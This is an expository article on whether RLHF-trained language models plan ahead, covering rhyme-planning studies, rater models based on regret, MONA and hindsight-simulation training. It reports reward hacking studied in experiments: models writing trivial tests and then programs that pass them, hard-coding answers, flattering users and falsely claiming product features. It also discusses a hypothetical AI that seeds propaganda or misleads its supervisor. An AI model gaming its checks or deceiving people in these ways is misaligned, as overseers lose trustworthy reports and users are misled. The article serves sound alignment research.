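This seems to conflict with the finding that, in all 23 models, the words of a line lead up to its rhyme, but the tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, which may have hidden a weak hint. The safest reading is that small models usually encode the coming rhyme sound but only sometimes build the sentence around it.

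The mechanism also varies between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information suitable for planning appears at the line break as models get larger, in all three model families it covers, but whether a model uses that information depends on the model. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Larger models planned more in all of these comparisons, and all the models were much smaller than the largest in use today. The results therefore probably understate how far ahead current assistants can plan.

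### Living with one's own mistakes

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage this kind of planning more than pretraining does. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is then given the correct "an" from the training text, so it loses accuracy on one token and never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own text, so the wrong article stays and the rest of the sentence has to follow it.

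If they are right, single-turn RLHF makes models more far-sighted than pretraining did, at least up to the end of the response. DPO should do this less, because the model learns from finished responses without writing any itself. The higher planning scores of instruction-tuned models are consistent with the suggestion but can't confirm it, since instruction tuning also includes supervised examples.

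### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models are trained on a much longer stretch of text at once. They write out their working before answering, often hidden from the user, and this reasoning trace counts as part of the response. If the answer can be checked, training can score the final answer alone and apply that score to the entire trace.

For example, a model working on a geometry problem tries coordinates, gives up at token 2,000, starts again with similar triangles and reaches the right answer at token 9,000. With no discounting between tokens, the decision to give up on coordinates gets full credit for the right answer, even though the answer came 7,000 tokens later.

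A single score is a less precise signal when the trace is long. The 2,000 tokens wasted on coordinates get the same credit as the triangles, and training can separate the two only by comparing many attempts at similar problems. Even so, training clearly favours early steps that help thousands of tokens later, and in tasks with tool calls the delay can be even longer.

A trace also lets the model plan in writing. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it appears in the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the model's internal activity. Written reasoning does not replace implicit planning. In studies they cite, researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. This suggests that the answer was shaping the trace before the model stated it.

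A model could also use its trace to work out what the user will need next, but single-turn training would reinforce that habit only if it improved the score of the current response.

### An early test on InstructGPT

In 2022, before most of this work, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment tried to test whether fine-tuning on whole responses makes models optimize beyond the next token. They called a model non-myopic if it would do worse on the next token in order to do better over several. They argued that pretraining gave no obvious incentive for this, but that feedback on complete responses did.

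Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between option A and option B. One option contained abuse and conspiracy theories, and the other was a friendly offer of help. They looked only at the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Because both letters are harmless, the researchers reasoned that a model that avoided the toxic option's letter must be anticipating the text that would follow.

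They averaged the results over 1,088 such prompts and compared them with 1,122 control prompts in which both options were toxic or both were harmless. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned clearly away from the toxic option, but text-curie-001 did not. The prompts combined about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests, and Murphy and Kinniment advise readers to imagine wider error bars.

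They also found a simpler explanation. The prompt shows the letter A right next to the abuse, so a model could learn to avoid letters that appear beside toxic text without anticipating anything. They proposed comparing prompts where the letter alone would be a complete answer with prompts where the model would have to repeat the whole option. Stronger avoidance in the second case would suggest that the model was taking the later words into account.

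The experiment provides little evidence about RLHF in any case. According to a footnote, OpenAI had trained most of these models on human demonstrations and on model responses that raters had given 7 out of 7. This method still selects whole responses, so whether an opening is used for training depends on what follows it, but it involves no reinforcement learning.

One commenter objected that an ordinary text predictor would behave the same way if its prompt described an AI that never says anything offensive. Choosing A would make the description less likely to be true, so a good predictor would avoid A. Murphy replied that the avoidance would then come from the prompt, and that his test was for models without one. The commenter then proposed training a second model to imitate the prompted one. The second model would avoid A without a prompt, and the commenter saw no reason to call one model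 myopic and the other not. This is a serious problem for the test, because Murphy and Kinniment's definition concerns why a model avoids a token, and the same avoidance can arise for several reasons.

Another objection was mathematical. The probability of two tokens is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A perfect predictor of single tokens is therefore also a perfect predictor of sequences, and doing worse on the first token can't improve its predictions. This is true of prediction, but a real model has limited capacity and may have to divide it between present and future tokens. Wu and colleagues measured that trade-off in GPT-2 and found it tiny. Letting the model devote all its computation to the next token, while a separate model processed the earlier text, lowered the loss only from 3.28 to 3.26. The objection doesn't apply to RLHF, where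 the score measures the quality of a response, not the accuracy of a prediction.

A third commenter doubted that myopia within a sentence has much to do with myopia over the timescales on which actions matter. The commenter said beam search would remove almost all of the first kind, but found it hard to believe that this would make much difference to whether a model is aligned. For example, searching with five beams improved the Reddit summaries, but that doesn't suggest the model had started choosing summaries for their effect on what readers did next.

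### Far-sighted until the response ends

A discount factor of 0 across turns means only that training gives no credit for anything after the end marker, so it is no reason to think that RLHF-trained models can't plan.

How far ahead training can reward a model for helping the user depends on how the conversation is divided into turns. If a tutor model explains fractions in one 3,000-token lecture, training can credit a definition in the second paragraph for making the ninth clearer. Single-turn training gives that definition no credit for helping in later turns if the same lesson is spread over ten short ones. This may encourage models to put everything into the current response, where it can still affect the score.

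The ten-day itinerary for Japan shows that an assistant can plan and still behave myopically. To write it, the assistant has to plan within the response, keeping the days in a sensible order, avoiding crossing the country twice and leaving time for the airport on day ten. But it may not ask whether any children are coming, because the benefit of asking would appear only after the user replied.

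## How a rater's foresight can enter the score

The single-turn update uses nothing from after the response, but the score r(x, y) can measure anything, including what the rater expects to happen later. For example, a chess coach might mark each of a pupil's moves out of ten as soon as the pupil plays it. If the mark depends on how much the move improves the pupil's chances of winning, a pupil who wants only a good mark for the present move will castle early and give up a pawn for a strong attack. The pupil doesn't have to think about the endgame because the coach has already taken it into account in the mark.

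A rater can do the same for an assistant by scoring a response according to the later effects the rater predicts. We can call this foresight scoring. The second premise of the argument, that training gives no credit for effects on later turns, is then false for every effect that raters expect, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. This is the most serious objection to the argument, and how much it matters depends on how raters judge in practice.

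### Two models of what raters judge

A developer who learns scores from comparisons must assume something about how raters choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two such assumptions in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Both apply to segments, which are stretches of behaviour of one or more steps.

Under the partial-return model, a rater adds up the rewards earned within each segment and tends to prefer the larger total:

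P(rater prefers A) = σ(rewards in A − rewards in B)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve again. Nearly all work on RLHF makes this assumption.

Under the regret model, a rater judges how far each segment falls short of the best decisions available. As in the token-level reading of DPO, V\*(x) is the best expected return from history x and Q\*(x, y) is the best after response y, but each step is now a whole turn. The advantage of a response is

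A\*(x, y) = Q\*(x, y) − V\*(x)

The best response has an advantage of 0, and every worse one has a negative advantage. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, added up over the segment, and the model is

P(rater prefers A) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

If chance plays no part, a segment's regret equals V\* at its start, minus the rewards earned along the way, minus V\* at its end. The regret model therefore includes the value of the situation at the segment's end, which the partial-return model leaves out. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, while the first car has lost nothing so far, so the partial-return model ranks the car that is about to crash higher, whereas the regret model ranks the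 car that escaped higher.

The models also differ in how they handle luck. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, the purchase is good under the partial-return model but still a poor decision under the regret model.

When the segments are two responses to the same history, V\*(x) cancels and the difference in regret is Q\*(x, y_A) − Q\*(x, y_B). Under either model, the rater's choice then depends on the difference between two numbers, one per response. A developer would fit the same network to the same choices in the same way, whether those numbers are immediate rewards or already include future rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that single-step comparisons effectively collapse the differences between preference models.

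### Why the discount factor stops mattering

In their later paper on mistaking advantage for reward, Knox and colleagues analyze what happens when raters judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A\*, which the developer then uses as a reward.

They prove that this mistake would do no harm if the network learned A\* exactly. Suppose that in every state the highest available reward is 0. No step can earn more than 0, so no return can exceed 0. A step that earns exactly 0 is always available, so the best possible return from every state is 0. The value of giving response y and then continuing as well as possible is therefore

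r(x, y) + γ × 0 = r(x, y)

The discount factor γ multiplies zero, so any value from 0 to 1 gives the same result. Advantages meet the condition by definition, because the best response always has an advantage of 0. A learner that picks the response with the highest advantage, without considering later turns, therefore does as well over the whole conversation as one that plans ahead using the original rewards.

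Later turns still carry weight, but the rater now sets it. V\* and Q\* contain whatever discount factor the rater applies, so a rater who cares only about the next two turns will train an assistant to serve those two turns.

Knox and colleagues use this result to reinterpret the training of ChatGPT and similar systems. The usual account relies on a bandit treatment that they call unexplained and on raters who judge only immediate reward. Neither is needed if raters judge by regret. In that case, the developer has been learning advantages all along, and it is right to pick the response with the best immediate score. Knox and colleagues think this may help to explain why the technique works so well. The interpretation is attractive, but the algorithm is the same on both accounts, so we can't tell from its success which one is true.

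A fitted network only approximates the advantages, so its best score may differ from 0 in some histories. Single-turn comparisons can't correct this, just as they couldn't detect the thank-you bonus. A single-turn learner, which treats conversations as bandit problems, is unaffected because it would pick the same response anyway, but a learner that adds up scores over many steps can go wrong. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that errors sometimes gave an agent a positive total for going round in a loop, so it had a reason never to finish. If every loop had a negative total, the agent had a reason to finish even when it should have carried on. Adding up the scores and picking the highest-scoring action at each step performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

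### Guess or ask, with a far-sighted rater

In the example of the customer list with ambiguous duplicates, asking had a return of 1.3 over two turns and guessing had 1.1. V\* is therefore 1.3, and the advantages are 0 for asking and −0.2 for guessing. A bandit learner given only these two advantages learns to favor asking. With the same starting odds and β as before, training raises the share of questions to 88%, just as whole-conversation training did, even though every episode ends after one response.

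However, the rater has to predict correctly. Suppose the rater assumes that a shared email address nearly always means a duplicate, and so expects the turn after a guess to score 0.9 when it really averages 0.5. The rater then gives guessing a total score of 1.5. The advantages become 0 for guessing and −0.2 for asking, and the trained model asks 12% of the time. Training never reaches the later turns that would have exposed the error. Even a rater who predicts correctly would still favour guessing, by 0.85 to 0.80, if they gave the second turn half weight.

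### MONA: foresight by design

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, deliberately combines a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted rater. At each step, the model learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for later. A step lasts until the environment responds or gives a reward, so a chatbot's step would naturally be one turn. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, an AI rater applying written principles, or something as elaborate as a prediction market. But the overseer must not base it on what the action actually led to. When the researchers did derive approval from outcomes, by letting a frozen model finish the task, the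 behaviour they wanted to prevent came back.

That behaviour is multi-step reward hacking, in which a model uses an early step to set up a later one and so earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive for it. Their proof uses a causal influence diagram, which shows which variables in a training setup affect which others. An agent has a "control incentive" over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives over the present state and reward and all later ones. A MONA agent has them only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, because nothing later counts towards what it maximises.

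The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what the objective rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could acquire a "character" elsewhere in its training and pursue reward hacks that MONA does not encourage.

Their main experiment has a model solve a programming problem in two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, first writes ten test cases, each a sample input with its correct output. An AI rater scores the tests between 0 and 1 on whether they are valid and correct, but its instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the problem. The model then writes the program, and its score depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement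 through training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the program's reward to reinforce the tests that had made that reward easy to earn. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor programs that passed them. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gives the example of a test that checks whether the program returns zero for an empty list, followed by a program that always returns zero. These models earned more reward during training than the MONA models but did worse on high-quality tests that neither group had seen.

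It isn't obvious why the MONA models wrote better tests. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lindner for a podcast, pointed out that trivial tests are also correct, so a rater who checks only correctness should give them full marks. Lindner replied that the AI rater probably had some bias towards comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks the bias is realistic, because a human overseer would also find trivial tests odd, even without knowing what the model meant to do with them. If he is right, some of the experiment's success came from foresight that the rater was not instructed to use.

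Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of foresight more directly in a grid world where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task after one box unless the agent blocks its view with another box. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised over one step did the job without blocking the camera. As the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the job, but optimising over too many led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating when it optimised over some intermediate number of steps.

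MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming task, a model can write a program that lists the expected answer to each test, and some models did so despite a penalty on long programs. Similarly, a chatbot can flatter in a single response, so MONA rewards it for calling a business plan brilliant if the rater likes to hear that. Farquhar and colleagues would leave this problem to other methods, and they recommend closer monitoring, rather than MONA, for today's systems.

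Farquhar and colleagues give Move 37 as an example of a good strategy that MONA could hardly have taught. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it baffled experts but turned out to be excellent. Filan is less sure, because he recalls that Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and he suspects that a top professional might have approved of it where a good amateur would not. Lindner finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to write one. Foresight scoring can therefore train a model to outperform its raters, as long as they can recognise a good move.

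### Can people approve without predicting?

AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah (later the senior author of the MONA paper) argued about this kind of training in 2020. Ngo thought that raters who approve actions in advance have a much harder job than raters who wait for results. If an agent sends an email, a rater under myopic training must decide immediately whether sending it was wise. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the rater can give the email 0 and reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives. Training AlphaGo by approval would have required someone who could already tell how good its moves were.

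Nor did Ngo think that this extra work bought any safety. Take any approval score M(x, y), let x′ be the history that follows, and define an ordinary reward as

R = M(x, y) − γ × (highest M available at x′)

M(x, y) equals R plus γ times the best value available next, so an agent that maximises its return on R will rank its options exactly as M does. Every short-sighted training scheme therefore has a far-sighted equivalent with the same optimal behaviour. If approval reflects which actions lead to power or money, the "myopic" agent learns to seek them too.

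Shah accepted the equivalence and agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but he disagreed about what happens when people make mistakes. He argued that a slightly wrong reward can make disastrous behaviour optimal, while a slightly wrong approval score usually can't, because a person looking at each action would object to the disastrous ones. His example was a game-playing agent that drove a racing boat in circles to collect points. A person judging each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circling.

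Ngo and Shah concluded that they disagreed mainly about how people decide what to approve of. Ngo held that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, so a competent rater would predict an action's results and judge those. Approval would then contain the same errors as reward, plus errors of prediction. Shah replied that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and work out consequences only when a situation is new. Most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by forecasting the results. He conceded that raters overseeing an agent more intelligent than themselves would probably have to judge by consequences, but he expected overseers to stay ahead of the agent with help from other AI systems.

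On either view, a response's later effects can influence the score an ordinary assistant receives. A rater who has taught maths may predict that a pupil will get stuck two questions later, or may simply have a habit of favouring explanations that check the pupil's understanding. That habit reflects many past lessons in which checking helped. It can't adapt to an unusual pupil, but a rater who takes the trouble to predict explicitly can.

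Ngo also argued that raters' predictions could lead them to reward manipulation. Filan put a version of this to Lindner, in which an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda for AI. A rater reads the opening paragraph, imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could be optimal under MONA but thought that training was unlikely to find it. The danger arises only if the rater foresees the good result but not the bad method, because a rater who foresees neither has no reason to reward the opening, and one who foresees both will object. Lindner thought that a person thinking a plan through would rarely foresee only the good result. He conceded that this could happen with a prediction market, which his paper lists as a possible source of approval, because some traders might foresee the good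 result and bet on it without anyone disapproving of the method.

### Do raters look ahead?

Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on people in their 2022 study. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid, and showed them pairs of short clips of the van moving. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

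They measured how well each model predicted these choices by its loss, where lower is better. The regret model scored 0.57, the partial-return model 0.62, and a coin toss would score 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave about a 57% chance to the choice the person actually made, compared with about 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for the coin. When the researchers compared only pairs with the same difference in money earned, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. These results are good evidence that these raters looked ahead, but most of what drove their choices remained unexplained.

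Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same game to test whether they could change how people judge. They showed some raters each clip's regret or partial return, trained others to calculate one of the two, and changed only the question for a third group. The first two methods moved people's choices towards the intended model, and changing the question worked in some settings. Training in regret did not carry over when people moved on to a spaceship game, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. But even the untrained raters in that game fitted the regret model better than trained raters fitted the partial-return model. People seem to look ahead naturally in such games, and the instructions and what the screen shows can affect how much they do it.

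Raters of chatbots have a harder task than the van's raters, who had driven the van themselves, knew what everything was worth and could see the whole map. Somebody comparing two replies to a stranger's question about a mortgage doesn't know what the stranger earns or how they will react to the advice. The grid-world results show that people can include the future in their judgments when they understand the situation, but they don't show that people do so when they rate conversations.

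More recent work on language models often assumes foresight. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research into how people imagine outcomes and alternatives, and introduces RePO, a training method based on regret. Regret here compares the best possible continuation with what the model that wrote the text was likely to do next, since a promising start is less useful if the model will continue it badly. In effect, RePO adds a term to DPO's score for how the rest of the response unfolds. The table gives the paper's results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. KTO, a rival method, learns from "good" and "bad" labels and accounts for people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy gains. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's,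 and the last two columns give the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO throughout, but KTO does about as well as RePO without assuming any foresight. The results support regret as a useful formula, but they don't show how human raters judge responses. The data couldn't have shown this, because Kim and colleagues used about 16,000 synthetic comparisons for the chat benchmarks and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones for mathematics. The steps in their theory are also steps of reasoning within one response.

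They say people commonly judge an incomplete line of reasoning less favourably than a finished, successful one. This may even count against clarifying questions, which leave the task unfinished. If chat raters have the same habit, they will mark a clarifying question down for being incomplete even when they could have worked out what it would lead to.

Two other papers from 2026 argue that quick comparisons favor responses that seem good at the time. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. When a related email later arrived, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. In two weeks they rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had relied on a chatbot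 when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness were not. With five ratings tested and only eight people, one result just under 0.05 is weak evidence. It is also unclear from the email prompts whether anyone had acted on the advice. Even so, users revised many of their first judgments of their own conversations, despite knowing far more about their circumstances than a hired rater would.

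Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that asking "which response is better?" within a single session favours agreement, validation and smooth conversation, especially when people seek advice about their lives. They add that a good mentor sometimes says unwelcome things, and the benefit may not appear until weeks later, when nobody is collecting ratings. They want developers to offer an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, in which people could choose a "coach" who challenges them. This is a position paper, and the studies it cites on flattery show more about what trained models do than about how raters reason. Raters could be rewarding flattery because they don't consider its later effects, or they could consider those effects and still enjoy agreement.

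Raters probably predict a response's effects less well the later those effects occur. Anyone who has used a spreadsheet can tell that a formula with a missing bracket will soon bring the user back for a fix, but almost no rater can tell whether advice to confront a brother will help the family by Christmas. Single-turn training can therefore give a response some credit for its effects on the next turn or two, and much less for anything that depends on facts the rater can't see.

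### Written standards for raters

A developer who wants scores to reflect more foresight can put that in the raters' written instructions. Such instructions matter most for AI raters, which can apply a long document to every comparison without tiring. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, tells the models to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also treats reliance on the model as acceptable when the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants a working script may be happy not to learn the language, but a student who has said they want to improve may need an explanation instead of the finished code.

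A rater applying this standard would have reason to prefer a hint to a complete solution for that student, even though the complete solution looks more helpful at first, so the later benefit would affect the score of a single response. How reliably this happens depends on how the rater interprets the document. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that raters have considerable discretion in interpreting such principles and often disagree. The AI rater in the MONA experiment apparently rewarded thorough tests when its instructions mentioned only correctness, and another rater could just as easily overlook something its instructions do mention.

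A rater can also know from the standard what to value but lack the facts needed to predict it. A conscientious rater scoring the ten-day itinerary for Japan might care a great deal about how the trip turns out, but not know about the toddler because the user hasn't mentioned one yet. To prefer a response that asks who is travelling, the rater has to realise that something important may be missing from the conversation.

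## Scoring and selecting by what users do afterwards

In hindsight scoring, the rater scores a response only after seeing or simulating what followed it. For example, if an assistant writes a ten-day itinerary for Japan and the user replies that a two-year-old is coming, the rater doesn't have to guess what the itinerary is missing and can score it lower. The single-turn training algorithm can stay the same.

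### Waiting before scoring

In their 2020 exchange, Shah pointed out that raters could watch a whole sequence of actions before approving or disapproving of each one, and Ngo called this "semi-myopia". The algorithm is still myopic because it adjusts each action using only that action's own score, but the score now reflects what actually happened.

For a conversation, the update becomes

update ∝ ∇ log π(y_t | x_t) × h(x_t, y_t, what followed)

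where h is the hindsight score. If h happens to equal the return G_t, this is exactly the whole-conversation update for turn t. The rater has then done the work of tracing good results back to the response that caused them, which the algorithm would otherwise do.

Hindsight scoring can still differ from ordinary reinforcement learning in practice. The rest of the conversation may come from a simulator or an older version of the model, and the model may not be trained on the later responses.

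Ngo thought that semi-myopia would make it easier to train capable systems but would also lead to more manipulation. Suppose ten actions together mislead a supervisor into thinking that a project is going wonderfully. If the supervisor reviews all ten before scoring them, they will approve of every one, so training reinforces the whole scheme. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have the same result if the supervisor rewarded only the tenth action, because it would pass the credit back to the earlier ones.

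### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Clarifying questions are an obvious case for judging responses in hindsight. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters mark such questions down as incomplete, and that this teaches models to assume what a user meant.

Their method gives an ambiguous query to several simulated users, each of whom wants a different answer. Suppose two users ask when the football season starts, and one means American football while the other means soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies only the first. If the model instead asks which sport they mean, each simulated user replies, a second model answers based on the reply, and both users may get the answer they wanted. A response's score is the share of users who end up with the right answer. Direct answers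 win ties, so a clarifying question wins only if it gets more users the right answer. The model is then trained on these comparisons with ordinary DPO.

The researchers tested this on questions people had typed into Google, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers it found. Every model in the table always asks a question before answering.

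| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO with simulated next turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Simulating the next turn beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the researchers used an off-the-shelf reward model trained on comparisons of general chat, while the simulated users knew the correct answers to these questions, so some of the gain may come from better information about the task.

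Teaching a model when to ask was harder. Versions that could choose between asking and answering asked a question about 60% of the time and scored 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6. Llama 2's 24.3 was less than a point above the 23.4 it would have scored by choosing at random and asking equally often.

### What shoppers think after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that when raters predict how a response will turn out, the response can influence their prediction, which is a more serious problem than inaccuracy. For example, if a shop's chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be happy with it and rates the conversation highly before the television arrives, so training rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

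Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they score. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another language model, called a "world model", then simulates whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. Developers can keep the chatbot's claims out of the world model's prompt, so that nothing the chatbot writes affects the simulation. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't gain by making it more wrong.

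In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. Each customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement had a utility of −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and provided 10,000 comparisons for training. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

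| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rated straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rated after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, rated straight after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Utility is negative only when a customer buys an unsuitable product, and it can't fall below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, even though satisfaction was almost perfect. When the much smaller Llama 2 served as the world model for its own PPO training, true utility still reached 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

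Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios, with chatbot responses that the researchers had generated beforehand. Straight after deciding, people rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

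These are large effects, but the shopping task suits hindsight unusually well. A single fact determines whether the purchase was good, and the customer learns it immediately after buying, whereas someone who takes advice about a career or a marriage has no such quick and clear way to judge it. The outcome that raters saw during training was also close to what the researchers later measured as true utility.

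The theory behind the method also depends on how far hindsight reaches. If raters see N steps of consequences, the later steps they don't see can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the user's discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, discounted future rewards can total at most 10. Ten steps of hindsight still allow an error of up to 3.1, and reducing that to 0.05 takes fifty steps. Hindsight that covers only one more turn of a conversation therefore gives almost no guarantee about anything later.

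### A reply that pleases the user

The customer list with ambiguous duplicates shows how scoring in hindsight can go wrong. Suppose the assistant has a third option, telling the user that the list needs no cleaning. This unearned reassurance scores 0.5 now. The user is pleased, moves on to drafting a newsletter and rates the next turn at 0.9. A careful overseer, who expects some customers to receive the newsletter twice, values that later turn at only 0.4. If both turns count in full and the overseer correctly predicts the results of the other two replies, the scores are as follows.

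| Reply | Score now | Next turn, rated by the user | Hindsight score | Next turn, valued by the overseer | Foresight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Reassure | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The reassurance ranks first under hindsight scoring and last under foresight scoring. If the three replies were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, ideal training on the hindsight scores produces a model that reassures 71% of the time. Ideal training on the foresight scores produces one that asks 87% of the time and reassures 2%.

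The numbers would change if hindsight covered a longer period, because the user would no longer rate the reassurance well after a few customers had complained about getting two newsletters. They would also change if the overseer believed the assistant, since the foresight score would then be 1.4 as well. Hindsight works best when consequences arrive soon and the user can recognise them, but it works badly when the response changes how the user judges those consequences.

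Farquhar and colleagues found with MONA that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes. In a direct response to RLHS, they say they would rather deal with flattery by helping overseers check responses than by including outcomes in the score. They expect this to be safer for future models that can plan in ways their overseers don't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest option, the overseer asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive option, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't carry out. The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be when the model itself continues the task, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. Using simulated outcomes is riskier,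 and relying entirely on real outcomes recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. With simulated outcomes, unlike real ones, a model can't learn to exploit features of the world that the simulator lacks.

RLHS uses simulated outcomes, so it is towards the risky end of this ranking. That seems acceptable for a shop chatbot, because the observed problem was a false claim within one response, which MONA's short horizon does not prevent. A chatbot that describes televisions also has few opportunities to manipulate later outcomes, far fewer than an agent with access to a company's accounts.

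### Users as raters

A company with millions of users can observe what people do next without simulating it. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research did this on its app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. A response counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and the researchers tried values of K from 1 to 8. (A K of 2 worked better than 1, though the paper prints an X where the size of the gain should be.)

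Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote several responses, usually four, and the app showed the one this reward model scored highest. The company didn't use the reward model to change the chatbot's parameters. The app therefore chose one response at a time, but the score was a prediction about later turns. In this respect the score resembles the Q that Jiang and colleagues estimate from logged conversations, though it predicts whether the user stays rather than a richer measure of success.

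In live tests, the best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A thirty-day test compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users, against the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
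| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at getting users to return. A developer who wants to reward later effects therefore still has to choose which ones, because a signal that improves the next ten minutes of a conversation can be a poor guide to whether the user comes back over the next month.

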